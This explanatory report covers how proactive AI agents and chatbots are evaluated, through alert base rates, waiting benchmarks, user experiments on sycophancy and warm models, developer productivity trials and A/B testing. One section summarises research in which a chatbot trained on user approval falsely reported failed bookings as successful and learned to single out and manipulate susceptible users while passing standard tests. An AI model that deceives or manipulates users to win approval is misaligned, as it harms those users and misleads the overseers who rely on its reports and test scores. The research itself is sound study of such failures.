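F and M change during the day, even for one person. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) estimate the cost of an email alert from what the user is probably doing, using evidence such as calendar entries, typing and noise in the room. They calculate the benefit from how fast the user loses by not knowing about the message. Most people look at their mail without prompting, so an alert saves only the time until they would have looked anyway:

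Net value = (expected loss per minute of delay × minutes until the user would look) − expected cost of interruption.

For example, suppose the user loses 2 points for each minute an urgent message is delayed, and nothing if an ordinary one is delayed. A new message has a 10 per cent chance of being urgent, so the expected loss from delay is 0.2 points per minute. An interruption loses the user 2 points if they are doing light work (an 80 per cent chance) and 30 if they are presenting (a 20 per cent chance), so the expected loss from interrupting is 1.6 + 6 = 7.6 points.

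- If the user will look in 30 minutes, an alert saves 6 points, for a net value of −1.6. The agent should wait.
- If the user won't look for two hours, it saves 24 points, for a net value of 16.4. The agent should send the alert.
- If the user will look in 30 minutes but the agent learns that the presentation is over, the interruption costs only 2 points and the net value is 4. The agent should send the alert.

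The same reasoning can justify a digest. Prompt attention to each of three messages might be worth 3 points, less than the 7.6-point penalty for an alert. The combined value is 9 points, so one alert about all three is worthwhile if its penalty is lower than that. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values can overstate the benefit, because messages that arrive together may concern the same thing.

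People also differ in how much they mind interruptions. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a review of research on phone and computer alerts, describes a survey in which Rosenthal and colleagues found such differences. One person might not mind an interruption at work that another would find very disruptive. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that systems should learn a separate model for each user. An operator that sets one alert threshold for all its customers will therefore alert some too often and others too rarely.

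Horvitz and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.9 between their system's estimates of urgency and the scores one of them gave 200 messages by hand. But the messages came from one person's mail over three days, and the test did not measure whether the alerts left anyone better off.

### Rare events

In another test, Horvitz and colleagues used 250 high-priority and 250 low-priority messages that a user had picked from a large inbox. An even split is reasonable for testing whether software can tell the two kinds apart. It is much less useful for estimating how many alerts will be worth reading, because urgent messages are rare in most inboxes.

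The base rate is the proportion of checks at which the event occurs. Suppose the mailbox agent makes 100,000 checks, and an urgent message is present at 1 in 1,000 of them. The agent detects 95 per cent of urgent messages and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of the other checks.

- Of the 100 urgent messages, it catches 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 99,900 other checks, 999 produce a false alarm.
- It sends 1,094 alerts in total, of which 95, or about 9 per cent, are correct.

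This agent makes the right decision at 99 per cent of its checks, and still more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. The share of correct alerts depends heavily on the base rate:

| How often the event occurs | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 check in 2 | 99% |
| 1 check in 20 | 83% |
| 1 check in 100 | 49% |
| 1 check in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 check in 10,000 | 1% |

A vendor that tests its agent on an even split of urgent and non-urgent messages could truthfully report that 99 per cent of its alerts are correct, but in a customer's normal inbox only 9 per cent would be. Catching every urgent message would raise that share only to 9.1 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms from 1 per cent of checks to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent.

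An agent can be worth having even if only nine per cent of its alerts are correct. For the mail sorter, the 95 correct alerts save 1,900 minutes and the 999 false alarms waste 999, so the agent saves time overall. For someone who is always presenting, the same false alarms would waste 9,990 minutes.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the agent checks. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop assistant that by default checks every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, whether to offer help. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it would raise 2.4 false alarms an hour, or about 19 in an eight-hour working day.

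This calculation treats every check as new, but successive checks of an inbox mostly cover the same messages. If the agent misjudges a newsletter headed "Last chance" once, it will probably misjudge it again 15 seconds later. An agent that remembers its decisions would send one false alarm about the newsletter, but an agent without a memory might send hundreds. The rate per check is therefore a poor guide to what the user experiences unless the operator also reports how the agent turns checks into alerts.

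### Windows, episodes and hours

The unit of counting can matter a lot in a test of heart monitoring. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that watches heart recordings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that often comes and goes. The test covered 69 people and 90.2 hours of recordings, divided into 32,475 ten-second windows. The reference labels marked 1,787 windows as atrial fibrillation, and these formed 47 continuous episodes. The agent was designed to alert after detecting the rhythm in three windows in a row.

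Two of the detectors they compared were a simple rule based on the intervals between heartbeats and ECGFounder, a model trained on a large number of heart recordings:

| Detector | Abnormal windows recognised | Episodes with no alert | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat rule | 78.8% | 49% (23 of 47) | 4.1 |
| ECGFounder | 99.8% | 74% (35 of 47) | 0.2 |

ECGFounder recognised nearly every abnormal window, yet the agent using it sent no alert in about three-quarters of the episodes. Long episodes contribute many windows, so a detector can score well on windows while the agent misses many short episodes. An alert requires three flagged windows in a row, and 14 episodes never met this condition. ECGFounder missed only about four abnormal windows in the whole test, so most of those 14 episodes must have been too short to trigger an alert. Another 21 episodes met the condition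 but got no alert, and many of these may be explained by the system holding back repeated alerts.

The waiting rule also prevented many false alarms. ECGFounder wrongly flagged roughly 4,000 normal windows, but the agent sent only about 19 alerts outside an episode.

Which detector is better depends on how the user weighs missed episodes against false alarms. Over the whole test, the heartbeat rule led to alerts in 12 more episodes than ECGFounder and to about 350 more false alarms, or 29 for each extra episode. By the threshold argument, the rule is the better choice only if missing an episode is more than 29 times as bad as a false alarm. Zhu, Jia and colleagues also added a language model to judge how urgent each case was, which led to alerts in three more episodes and about 43 more false alarms. They saw no clear net benefit, which is a fair conclusion for a difference of three episodes.

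The study counted an alert wherever it fell within an episode and did not report how long after the start it came. In many monitoring tasks, an alert is useful only if it comes soon enough. An agent that reports a ticket sale after the tickets have sold out has detected the event, but too late for the user to buy one. Counting late alerts as misses partly solves this, but an alert one minute past the deadline then scores the same as no alert at all. It is better to report the delay separately, including the slowest cases as well as the average.

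### SentinelBench

An agent's ability to wait for an event is hard to test fairly on real websites. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* (2025) gives the example of watching a software project's page until 10,000 people have bookmarked it. That happens only once, so researchers can't rerun it to compare two agents.

*SentinelBench* (Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) makes such events repeatable by playing them from a script on simulated websites while the agent watches. The test, released in June 2026, has 100 tasks on ten sites, including sites for email, team chat, stock trading and music. By default, a task lasts up to ten minutes, and the event comes at a random moment during that time. The agent reports by filling in a contact form.

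The tasks are of three kinds:

- In 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to watch and report, for example when a share price reaches $500.
- In 42 active tasks, it has to do something on the site, such as open each chat to look for an attachment or "like" a song whose lyrics mention a subway.
- In 20 tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out.

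Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues added the tasks without an event because an agent passes a passive task if it reports at any point after the event, even if it didn't notice the event. An agent could therefore ignore the website and report success after nine and a half minutes. Since the events are spread evenly over the ten minutes, it would pass about 36 of the 38 passive tasks. It would fail all 20 tasks without an event, however, and its reaction times would be very slow.

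This works as a deterrent, but an individual pass can still be unearned. An agent that mistakes an unrelated message for the right one passes if the right one has already arrived. Requiring the agent to identify the message or price it saw would catch that error.

The extra tasks also give credit for doing nothing, so an agent that never reports or acts would score 20 per cent. OpenAI's older GPT-4o model scored 46 per cent with one set of tools, but that includes all 20 tasks without an event, so it passed only 26 of the 80 in which something happened. Reporting the two groups separately is much more informative, as with the airline tasks in τ-bench.

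SentinelBench measures success, reaction time (from the event to the report) and cost. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues used it to compare two ways of waiting. A "sleep" tool pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds, after which the agent looks at the page again. A "wait-for" tool takes a description of the event and compares the page's text with an earlier copy about once a second. It calls the language model only when something new appears, to ask whether this is the event. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, on its low reasoning setting, got these results with each tool:

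| Longest wait | Tool | Success | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Sleep | 68% | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
| 10 minutes | Wait-for | 75% | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
| 40 minutes | Sleep | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 s |
| 40 minutes | Wait-for | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 s |

The sleep tool was expensive because agents paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, and the model's check of the page after each pause added to the cost. One task cost $31.15. With the wait-for tool, the cost hardly rose as the wait grew longer.

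In the longer test, most failures with the sleep tool came from the agent giving up early. The agent sometimes filled in the form to say that it had checked the chats and not found the message. This report is honest, but it interrupts the user and leaves nobody watching the chats. Agents with the wait-for tool were slightly more likely to miss the event altogether.

With 40-minute waits, the sleep tool reacted about 16 seconds faster and cost $4.17 more. By these medians, the extra speed is worth the money only if each minute of delay costs the user more than about $16. That might be true of some share trades, but it is very unlikely for most email. The comparison is rough, because reaction time is measured only on tasks the agent passed, and the two versions passed different tasks. An agent that catches only the obvious events can therefore look fast.

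The nearly tenfold difference in cost is far too large to be due to chance. The 13-point difference in success is less certain with only 100 tasks, and the seven-point difference in the shorter test could easily be noise. Newer models may be better at waiting than GPT-5.4, but the difference in cost, like the *AlphaEval* results, is a reason to test the whole product.

### How other tests count errors

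Three other tests of when to act score different things, so their results are hard to compare with SentinelBench's or with one another's:

| Test | What it scores | False alarm | Missed event | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelBench | A whole task | A report before the event, or when there is none | No report by the end | Reaction time, for passed tasks |
| ProAgentBench | A selected moment of computer work | An offer of help when the user did not turn to an AI | No offer when the user did | Not scored |
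| PM-Bench | An action at a step in a simulated week | An action that is not due | A due action not taken | Recorded separately |
| VitalAgent | A ten-second window, an episode and an hour | An alert outside an episode | An episode without an alert | Not scored |

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, used more than 500 hours of real computer work, mostly by students. The agent sees what a user has been doing for the past five minutes and predicts whether the user needs help. Tang and colleagues treat precision (the share of offers that were right) as a measure of interruption, and recall (the share of needs the agent caught) as a measure of coverage. They combine the two into an F1 score:

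F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct offers, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed events.

The test's negative moments, when users needed no help, were chosen to resemble the positive ones, so that an agent couldn't score well just by staying silent when the user was idle. As a result, the test doesn't reflect how often users need help in ordinary work. The published scores imply that they needed it at about half the test moments. On such a test, an agent that always offers help gets an F1 of 66.7 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2, given plain instructions, scored only slightly better, at 69.5 per cent. It caught 81 per cent of the needs, but its precision implies that it also offered help at 52 per cent of the moments when nobody needed any. That rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, because these moments were deliberately difficult, but the test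 can't show how much lower.

F1 also weights false alarms and missed events equally, even when one is worse for the user. Suppose there are 100 events. Agent X catches 90 and raises 50 false alarms, while agent Y catches 60 and raises none. Both have an F1 of 0.75. For the mail sorter, X's mistakes add up to 250 lost minutes and Y's to 800. Someone who loses 20 minutes to each false alarm and 10 to each missed event would lose 1,100 minutes with X and only 400 with Y. An operator should therefore ask for the separate counts and use them to calculate how much time its own users would lose.

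*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether an agent remembers to do things at the right time. The agent works through 80 steps of a simulated week while keeping track of 81 tasks, such as taking medicine at nine or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear only if the agent chooses to check a source such as the clock, email or bank balance.

The main score is again F1, computed from counts added up over all the steps. The evaluation separately records late actions, false alarms and actions based on an instruction that the user has since changed. The separate record of lateness is useful because the main formula, read literally, penalizes a late action more than a forgotten one. An event task done one step late counts as a miss at the right step and a false alarm at the next. An agent that does nine of ten tasks on time and the tenth late would score 0.90, while one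 that never does the tenth would score 0.95. That may be right for a dose of medicine that is dangerous to take late, but it is wrong for most errands.

Liu and Gabriel tried several ways to make agents check more often. These totals and averages are for eight models:

| Method | False alarms | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reminders | 199 | 60.0% |
| Agent decides whether to get reminders | 178 | 65.1% |
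| A reminder every 30 minutes | 489 | 57.8% |

Agents reminded every half hour caught 15.8 per cent of the tasks whose cues came from sources other than the clock, compared with 10 per cent when they could decide for themselves when to check, but they also took nearly three times as many wrong actions. A group of cooperating agents made 1,661 checks, against 106 for single agents without reminders, and caught only 5 per cent of these tasks. More frequent checking doesn't guarantee better monitoring, and a score based on the number of checks would have ranked the group first. All eight models faced the same simulated week, so the size of these effects might differ in another week.

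### What a script leaves out

In a scripted test, the hundredth false alarm counts the same as the first. Real users may start to ignore an agent that is usually wrong, a problem familiar to hospital staff from bedside alarms. If the mailbox agent detects 95 per cent of urgent messages but its user opens only half of its alerts, the user learns of fewer than 48 per cent in time, while the agent's detection score stays at 95. Tang and colleagues cite this kind of fatigue as their reason for measuring precision, but their test uses recordings, so nobody in it received an offer of help. They leave trials with live users to future work.

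The recordings also can't show which offers people would have welcomed. ProAgentBench counts a need only when the user turned to an AI, so a useful suggestion that the user hadn't thought of would count as a false alarm. And someone who opened a chatbot to ask a question may not have wanted an assistant to offer help a minute earlier.

Scripted tests tend to make the event clearer than it would be in real use. In one SentinelBench task, the agent had to report any message about a failure in a payment system. The background messages included complaints about the checkout page, which might or might not have had the same cause. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues replaced those complaints because they wanted to test waiting rather than the resolution of ambiguous instructions. That suited their purpose, but the mailbox agent would face such messages every day, and two users might disagree about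 whether one deserved an alert. Most of the SentinelBench conditions are also objective and lasting, which makes them easier tests than a price that dips below $500 for 20 seconds.

Users may also check their inbox less often once they trust the agent, perhaps twice a day instead of every half hour. In the model of Horvitz and colleagues, the penalty for a missed message grows with the time until the user would have found it unprompted. At 2 points per minute, the penalty is 60 points for an urgent message that waits 30 minutes and 480 points for one that waits four hours. The agent's missed messages would then do eight times as much harm as before, with no change in its test score.

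## Controlled experiments: what users like and what serves them

Scripted tests involve no real users, so researchers use controlled experiments to find out whether the version of an agent people like is also good for them. They randomly assign participants to different versions, then measure participants' ratings or wish to return, along with an outcome closer to user welfare. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the version itself.

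### Flattering advice

Advice about quarrels is the clearest case of a conflict between what users like and what serves them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user or flattery of them, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and registered their analysis plans beforehand.

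In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault. The forum had blamed the poster in each dispute, and participants read a reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to approve or disapprove of what they had done.

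Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of getting the flattering version instead of the critical one:

| Question | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right was your behaviour? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Are you willing to apologise or make amends? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
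| How good was the response? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would you use this adviser again? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the flattering version more, so an operator relying on any of the usual proxies would have picked it. But it left people less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had used the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had used the flattering one. The letters were an exploratory measure, but they lend some support to the finding because writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box.

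Cheng and colleagues tested two changes that an operator might hope would reduce a reply's effect on people's judgement. Making the reply sound like a machine instead of a warm friend didn't reduce the effect. Telling participants that an AI, not a person, had written the reply lowered their ratings of it but left the effect about the same. The effect was stronger among participants who thought the adviser was objective.

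The experiments had no neutral version. According to the instructions printed in a 2025 preprint of the paper, one live chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other had to treat them as the opposite. The results therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues respond that participants often took neutral replies as approval. That is plausible, but few operators are choosing between a chatbot that flatters users and one that criticizes them.

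This matters most for the live chats, where nobody knew who had been at fault and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had at least agreed that the user was wrong. Some live-chat participants who talked to the critical chatbot had probably behaved well, so their low ratings may have been fair, and an apology may not have been in their interest. The imagined disputes are therefore better evidence that flattery served people badly, while the live chats are better evidence that it affects how people see their own lives.

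The researchers also measured sycophancy in eleven models, tested in 2025 and since superseded, which affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Shaoshuai Meng questioned this human baseline in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment that *Science* published in July 2026. Highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people treat each other in person. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng as saying, "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically."

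In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right baseline depends on the role people expect the AI to play. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as a neutral outsider. A second baseline, from paid online workers, gave similar results, but Cheng and colleagues left open whether a baseline from friends would do the same. Meng's objection to the 49 per cent figure is a good one, but it doesn't affect the experiments, which compared one reply with another.

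Meng also warned that a less agreeable AI might seem less empathetic and that fewer people might adopt it. In the live chats, the less agreeable chatbot scored 0.61 points lower on the question about using the chatbot again, which gives a rough idea of the effect on adoption. A chatbot that disagreed only when it had reason to would probably lose less.

### Four weeks with a friendly model

Testing whether people keep liking what they liked at first takes more than one conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89 per cent finished the study.

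The researchers made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting a "steering vector", a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with seeking a relationship. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend might, while the coolest was formal and distant. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

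The table compares the warm versions with the cool ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Warm minus cool, average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Warm fell, cool rose |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | The gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for warm |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for warm |
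| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

In the first session, the warm models led by 11 points on engagement. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. It shrank by about 0.36 points per session, so if it kept shrinking at that rate, it would disappear after a little over 30 sessions, or about six weeks of weekday sessions. An operator that chose a version based on first impressions would greatly overestimate how much its regular users would enjoy the warmth.

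Participants grew more attached to the models, becoming sadder about the conversations ending, even as they enjoyed the warm ones less. Much of this increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. This share didn't differ clearly between the warm and cool groups, because many people using the coldest version also said goodbye.

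People's mood after a chat was 2.5 points better with the warm models than with the cool ones, though this advantage faded too. The better mood didn't carry over into their lives outside the chats. After a month, the difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) on loneliness and social connection. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects.

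Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and their attachment rose or fell. In 23 per cent, attachment rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency. Chance alone would put about a quarter of participants in each group, so this figure by itself is not strong evidence of dependency. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cool one, about one more showed this pattern, although the evidence is fairly weak (one-sided p = 0.025).

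Users rated the warm versions as more engaging but not as more helpful, so the question an operator asks seems to matter. Changing the question isn't a general remedy, though, because Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering answers higher for quality.

Everyone in the four-week trial talked to an AI, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, but participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies. Two other experiments come closer to answering the question. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

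In the other, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 participants gave up AI for 14 days and 319 gave it up for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between use and loneliness, which could arise because lonely people use chatbots more. But participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have made plans with friends because they expected to have more time. Because participants gave up every kind of AI, the experiment can't show which features did the harm.

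### A chatbot tested on wellbeing

An operator can also start with the outcome it wants and design the agent to produce it. Flourish is a phone app with a chatbot called Sunnie, which talks to users about their mood and then suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested the app on 486 students at three American institutions over six weeks in autumn 2024. One group got the app and was asked to use it at least twice a week, while the other went on a waiting list.

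The researchers judged the app by the students' wellbeing rather than relying on whether they liked it. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, which would put the average student with the app ahead of about 63 per cent of the other group. Loneliness fell in both groups but faster with the app, and belonging and resilience improved. Mindfulness held steady with the app and declined without it. The app had no clear effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

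The evidence for these benefits is tentative. Of the eight main outcomes, six had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. If the researchers had applied the correction for multiple tests that Cheng and colleagues used, none of the six would have been significant at the 5 per cent level. The number of outcomes that moved in the right direction is still somewhat encouraging, but the outcomes overlap, so they aren't six separate confirmations.

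The waiting list is another problem. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that students who got a new app may have felt better because somebody was paying attention to them, or because they thought the researchers hoped they would. About a third of the students missed at least one survey. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and another advises it and owns shares.

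The trial doesn't contradict the four-week study, which compared styles of conversation and had no group without AI. Flourish may have helped because it directed students back to other people, as its makers suspect. But the app also had badges, reminders and a streak counter, and the trial can't separate their effects from those of the chatbot or the activities. Testing versions with and without each part would show which parts are worth keeping.

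How often students used the app would have been a poor substitute for these outcomes. Only 43 per cent of students with the app met the target of using it two days a week throughout the experiment, so a team tracking only usage might have judged it a disappointment. More insistent reminders could have raised that percentage without making anyone less lonely.

### Training a model on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a model on user approval. A simulated user gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

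One of their settings closely resembles the flight agent. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give poor feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. A rating collected at the end of the chat would reward this false claim, but an end-state check would show that no ticket had been booked.

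The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch because no booking fails when a user decides not to fly.

In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them in things like drug use. It gave the other users sensible advice.

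Standard tests largely missed this. With 2 per cent of users open to manipulation, the model scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity after training as before. More questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Reading real conversations would be more likely to catch it. But if the chatbot misbehaved with 2 per cent of users, a random sample of 100 conversations would include no examples about 13 per cent of the time, and the reviewer would have to recognise any it did include.

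Adding ordinary safety training made the model's test scores more misleading. The scores improved, but the training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data.

Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so it shows what training can do if some people reward bad behaviour, but not whether real people do. Later experiments largely show that they do. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to advice that left them less willing to make amends. This held across personalities and levels of experience with AI, so the susceptible group may be much larger than 2 per cent. Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings overstated how much people would keep enjoying a warm model.

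Neither group trained a model on its participants' ratings, so these experiments did not test whether training on real users' approval leads to targeted manipulation. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is closer to a real case of training on user approval. The model in the simulation was small, and a current one might behave better or might be better at finding the users who reward it.

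### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge a benefit even when nobody is flattering them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared programmers' impressions of how much time AI saved them with the times they recorded.

Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 per cent, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

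A task that would take two hours without AI would take about 143 minutes with it, but the programmer would remember it taking about 96. Both figures are based on the programmers' own reports, the first on the time they logged for each task and the second on their overall impression. The logs were evidently more accurate, which matters for any operator that surveys its staff.

The slowdown was measured in a particular group using early-2025 tools on large projects with strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned against extending the result to other settings or later models, and it is now well out of date. The more lasting finding is the gap between participants' believed and measured speed.

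METR (2026) tried to update the result with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. The ten programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real gains were probably larger.

The study was difficult to run because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Lowering the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

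This can badly distort the result. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take an hour each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours alone or two hours with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the time from 48 hours to 12, a saving of 75 per cent. If the programmer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show no saving.

This had started in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. It also became unclear how long a task had taken, because some programmers now ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy.

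Time saved is also a proxy for the value of the work. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might, for example, use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard was of little use. METR doubts even the lower figures. It was able to check the published work of two people who had claimed, on several questions, at least a tenfold gain, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

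### Longer use, free choice and rare harms

Nearly all of these participants had agreed to use whatever the researchers gave them, whereas customers can leave. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return to the chatbot, but didn't observe whether they did. Someone who enjoys being told they are right might regret it days later, after the other person in the dispute has stopped answering their calls. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the main check on a service that wastes users' time is that they can decide to stay away, and an experiment that schedules every session removes that check.

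The chatbot trials lasted six weeks at most, too short to show whether small effects on loneliness would build up over years or fade as people get used to the technology. The participants were mostly British or American adults, or students. None of the experiments tested a customer-service agent, where a user's main problem is often a lack of information rather than a wish for approval.

Studies of this size can't reliably detect rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 participants would have about an 82 per cent chance of including no one who was harmed. At that rate, a service with ten million users would harm about 1,000 of them. Researchers also rightly screen and monitor participants for safety, which makes the people at greatest risk even less likely to appear in the results.

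## Field experiments in live services

A field experiment runs inside a working service, on people who came for their own reasons and can leave when they like. It is usually an A/B test. In the airline's case, software randomly assigns each passenger to version A or B of the flight agent and keeps them on that version if they return. It records what happens to each passenger, then compares the two versions' average results.

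Apart from the version they used, the two groups should differ only by chance, and the airline can calculate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce. Suppose 20 per cent of A's passengers contact the airline again within a week, compared with 18.5 per cent of B's. With 1,000 passengers in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −2 to 5 percentage points, so B could easily be worse. With 10,000 in each group, the interval runs from 0.4 to 2.6 points.

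Live tests are useful partly because people are bad at guessing which changes will help. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. It also recommended constantly running A/A tests, which give both groups the same version. About one A/A test in twenty should show a significant difference by chance, and a higher rate means something is wrong with the set-up.

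Recording faults can also look like success. In one Microsoft test, a change that slightly slowed the page increased the number of recorded clicks because the delay gave the messages that recorded them more time to arrive. Several browsers had been dropping these messages when users left the page.

Engineers can find and fix faults like that, but choosing the measure used to pick the better version is harder. Kohavi and colleagues call this measure the Overall Evaluation Criterion.

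### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

During an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user went up by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked good compared with the results.

Both measures were close to the long-term goals Microsoft's executives had for Bing, which included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. By those measures, the bug ranked among the best changes anyone had tried.

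Kohavi and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the query count into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

In an A/B test of a search engine, the number of users is not a useful measure, because the experimenter decides how many users each version gets. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Sessions per user should go up, since satisfied people come back. Queries per session should generally go down, because a good search engine answers the question quickly.

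Here is an invented example that matches the reported rise in queries:

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing working normally | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Bing with the bug | 9.8 | 2.25 | 22.05 |

The total number of queries rises by 10 per cent although both factors have moved in the wrong direction, with fewer sessions per user and more queries per session. Sessions per user became a key part of Bing's criterion for judging experiments. Queries per session also falls when people give up, so Kohavi and colleagues wanted to reduce it only if users still completed their tasks.

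Sessions per user is the better measure, but it is harder to use. A longer test normally gives a more precise result because it includes more users, but the variation in sessions per user grew over a month about fast enough to cancel that benefit. A precise result therefore required more users per day.

An airline couldn't just copy Bing's criterion, because a passenger who keeps coming back to the support chat probably still has a problem. But it could break down messages per cancelled booking into contacts per booking multiplied by messages per contact. The airline would want fewer contacts, but it would want shorter ones only if the agent still explained every option. The equivalent of Bing's returning searcher is a passenger who books another flight, which might not happen for a year.

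### A week's test and a year's result

In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Tests on those platforms typically last three days to three months, but the companies care most about results over a quarter or a year.

The experts mostly agreed that a change which helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. This is fairly reassuring, but two months is still short, and companies tend to stop tests early when results are very good or very bad, so the long tests on record aren't typical.

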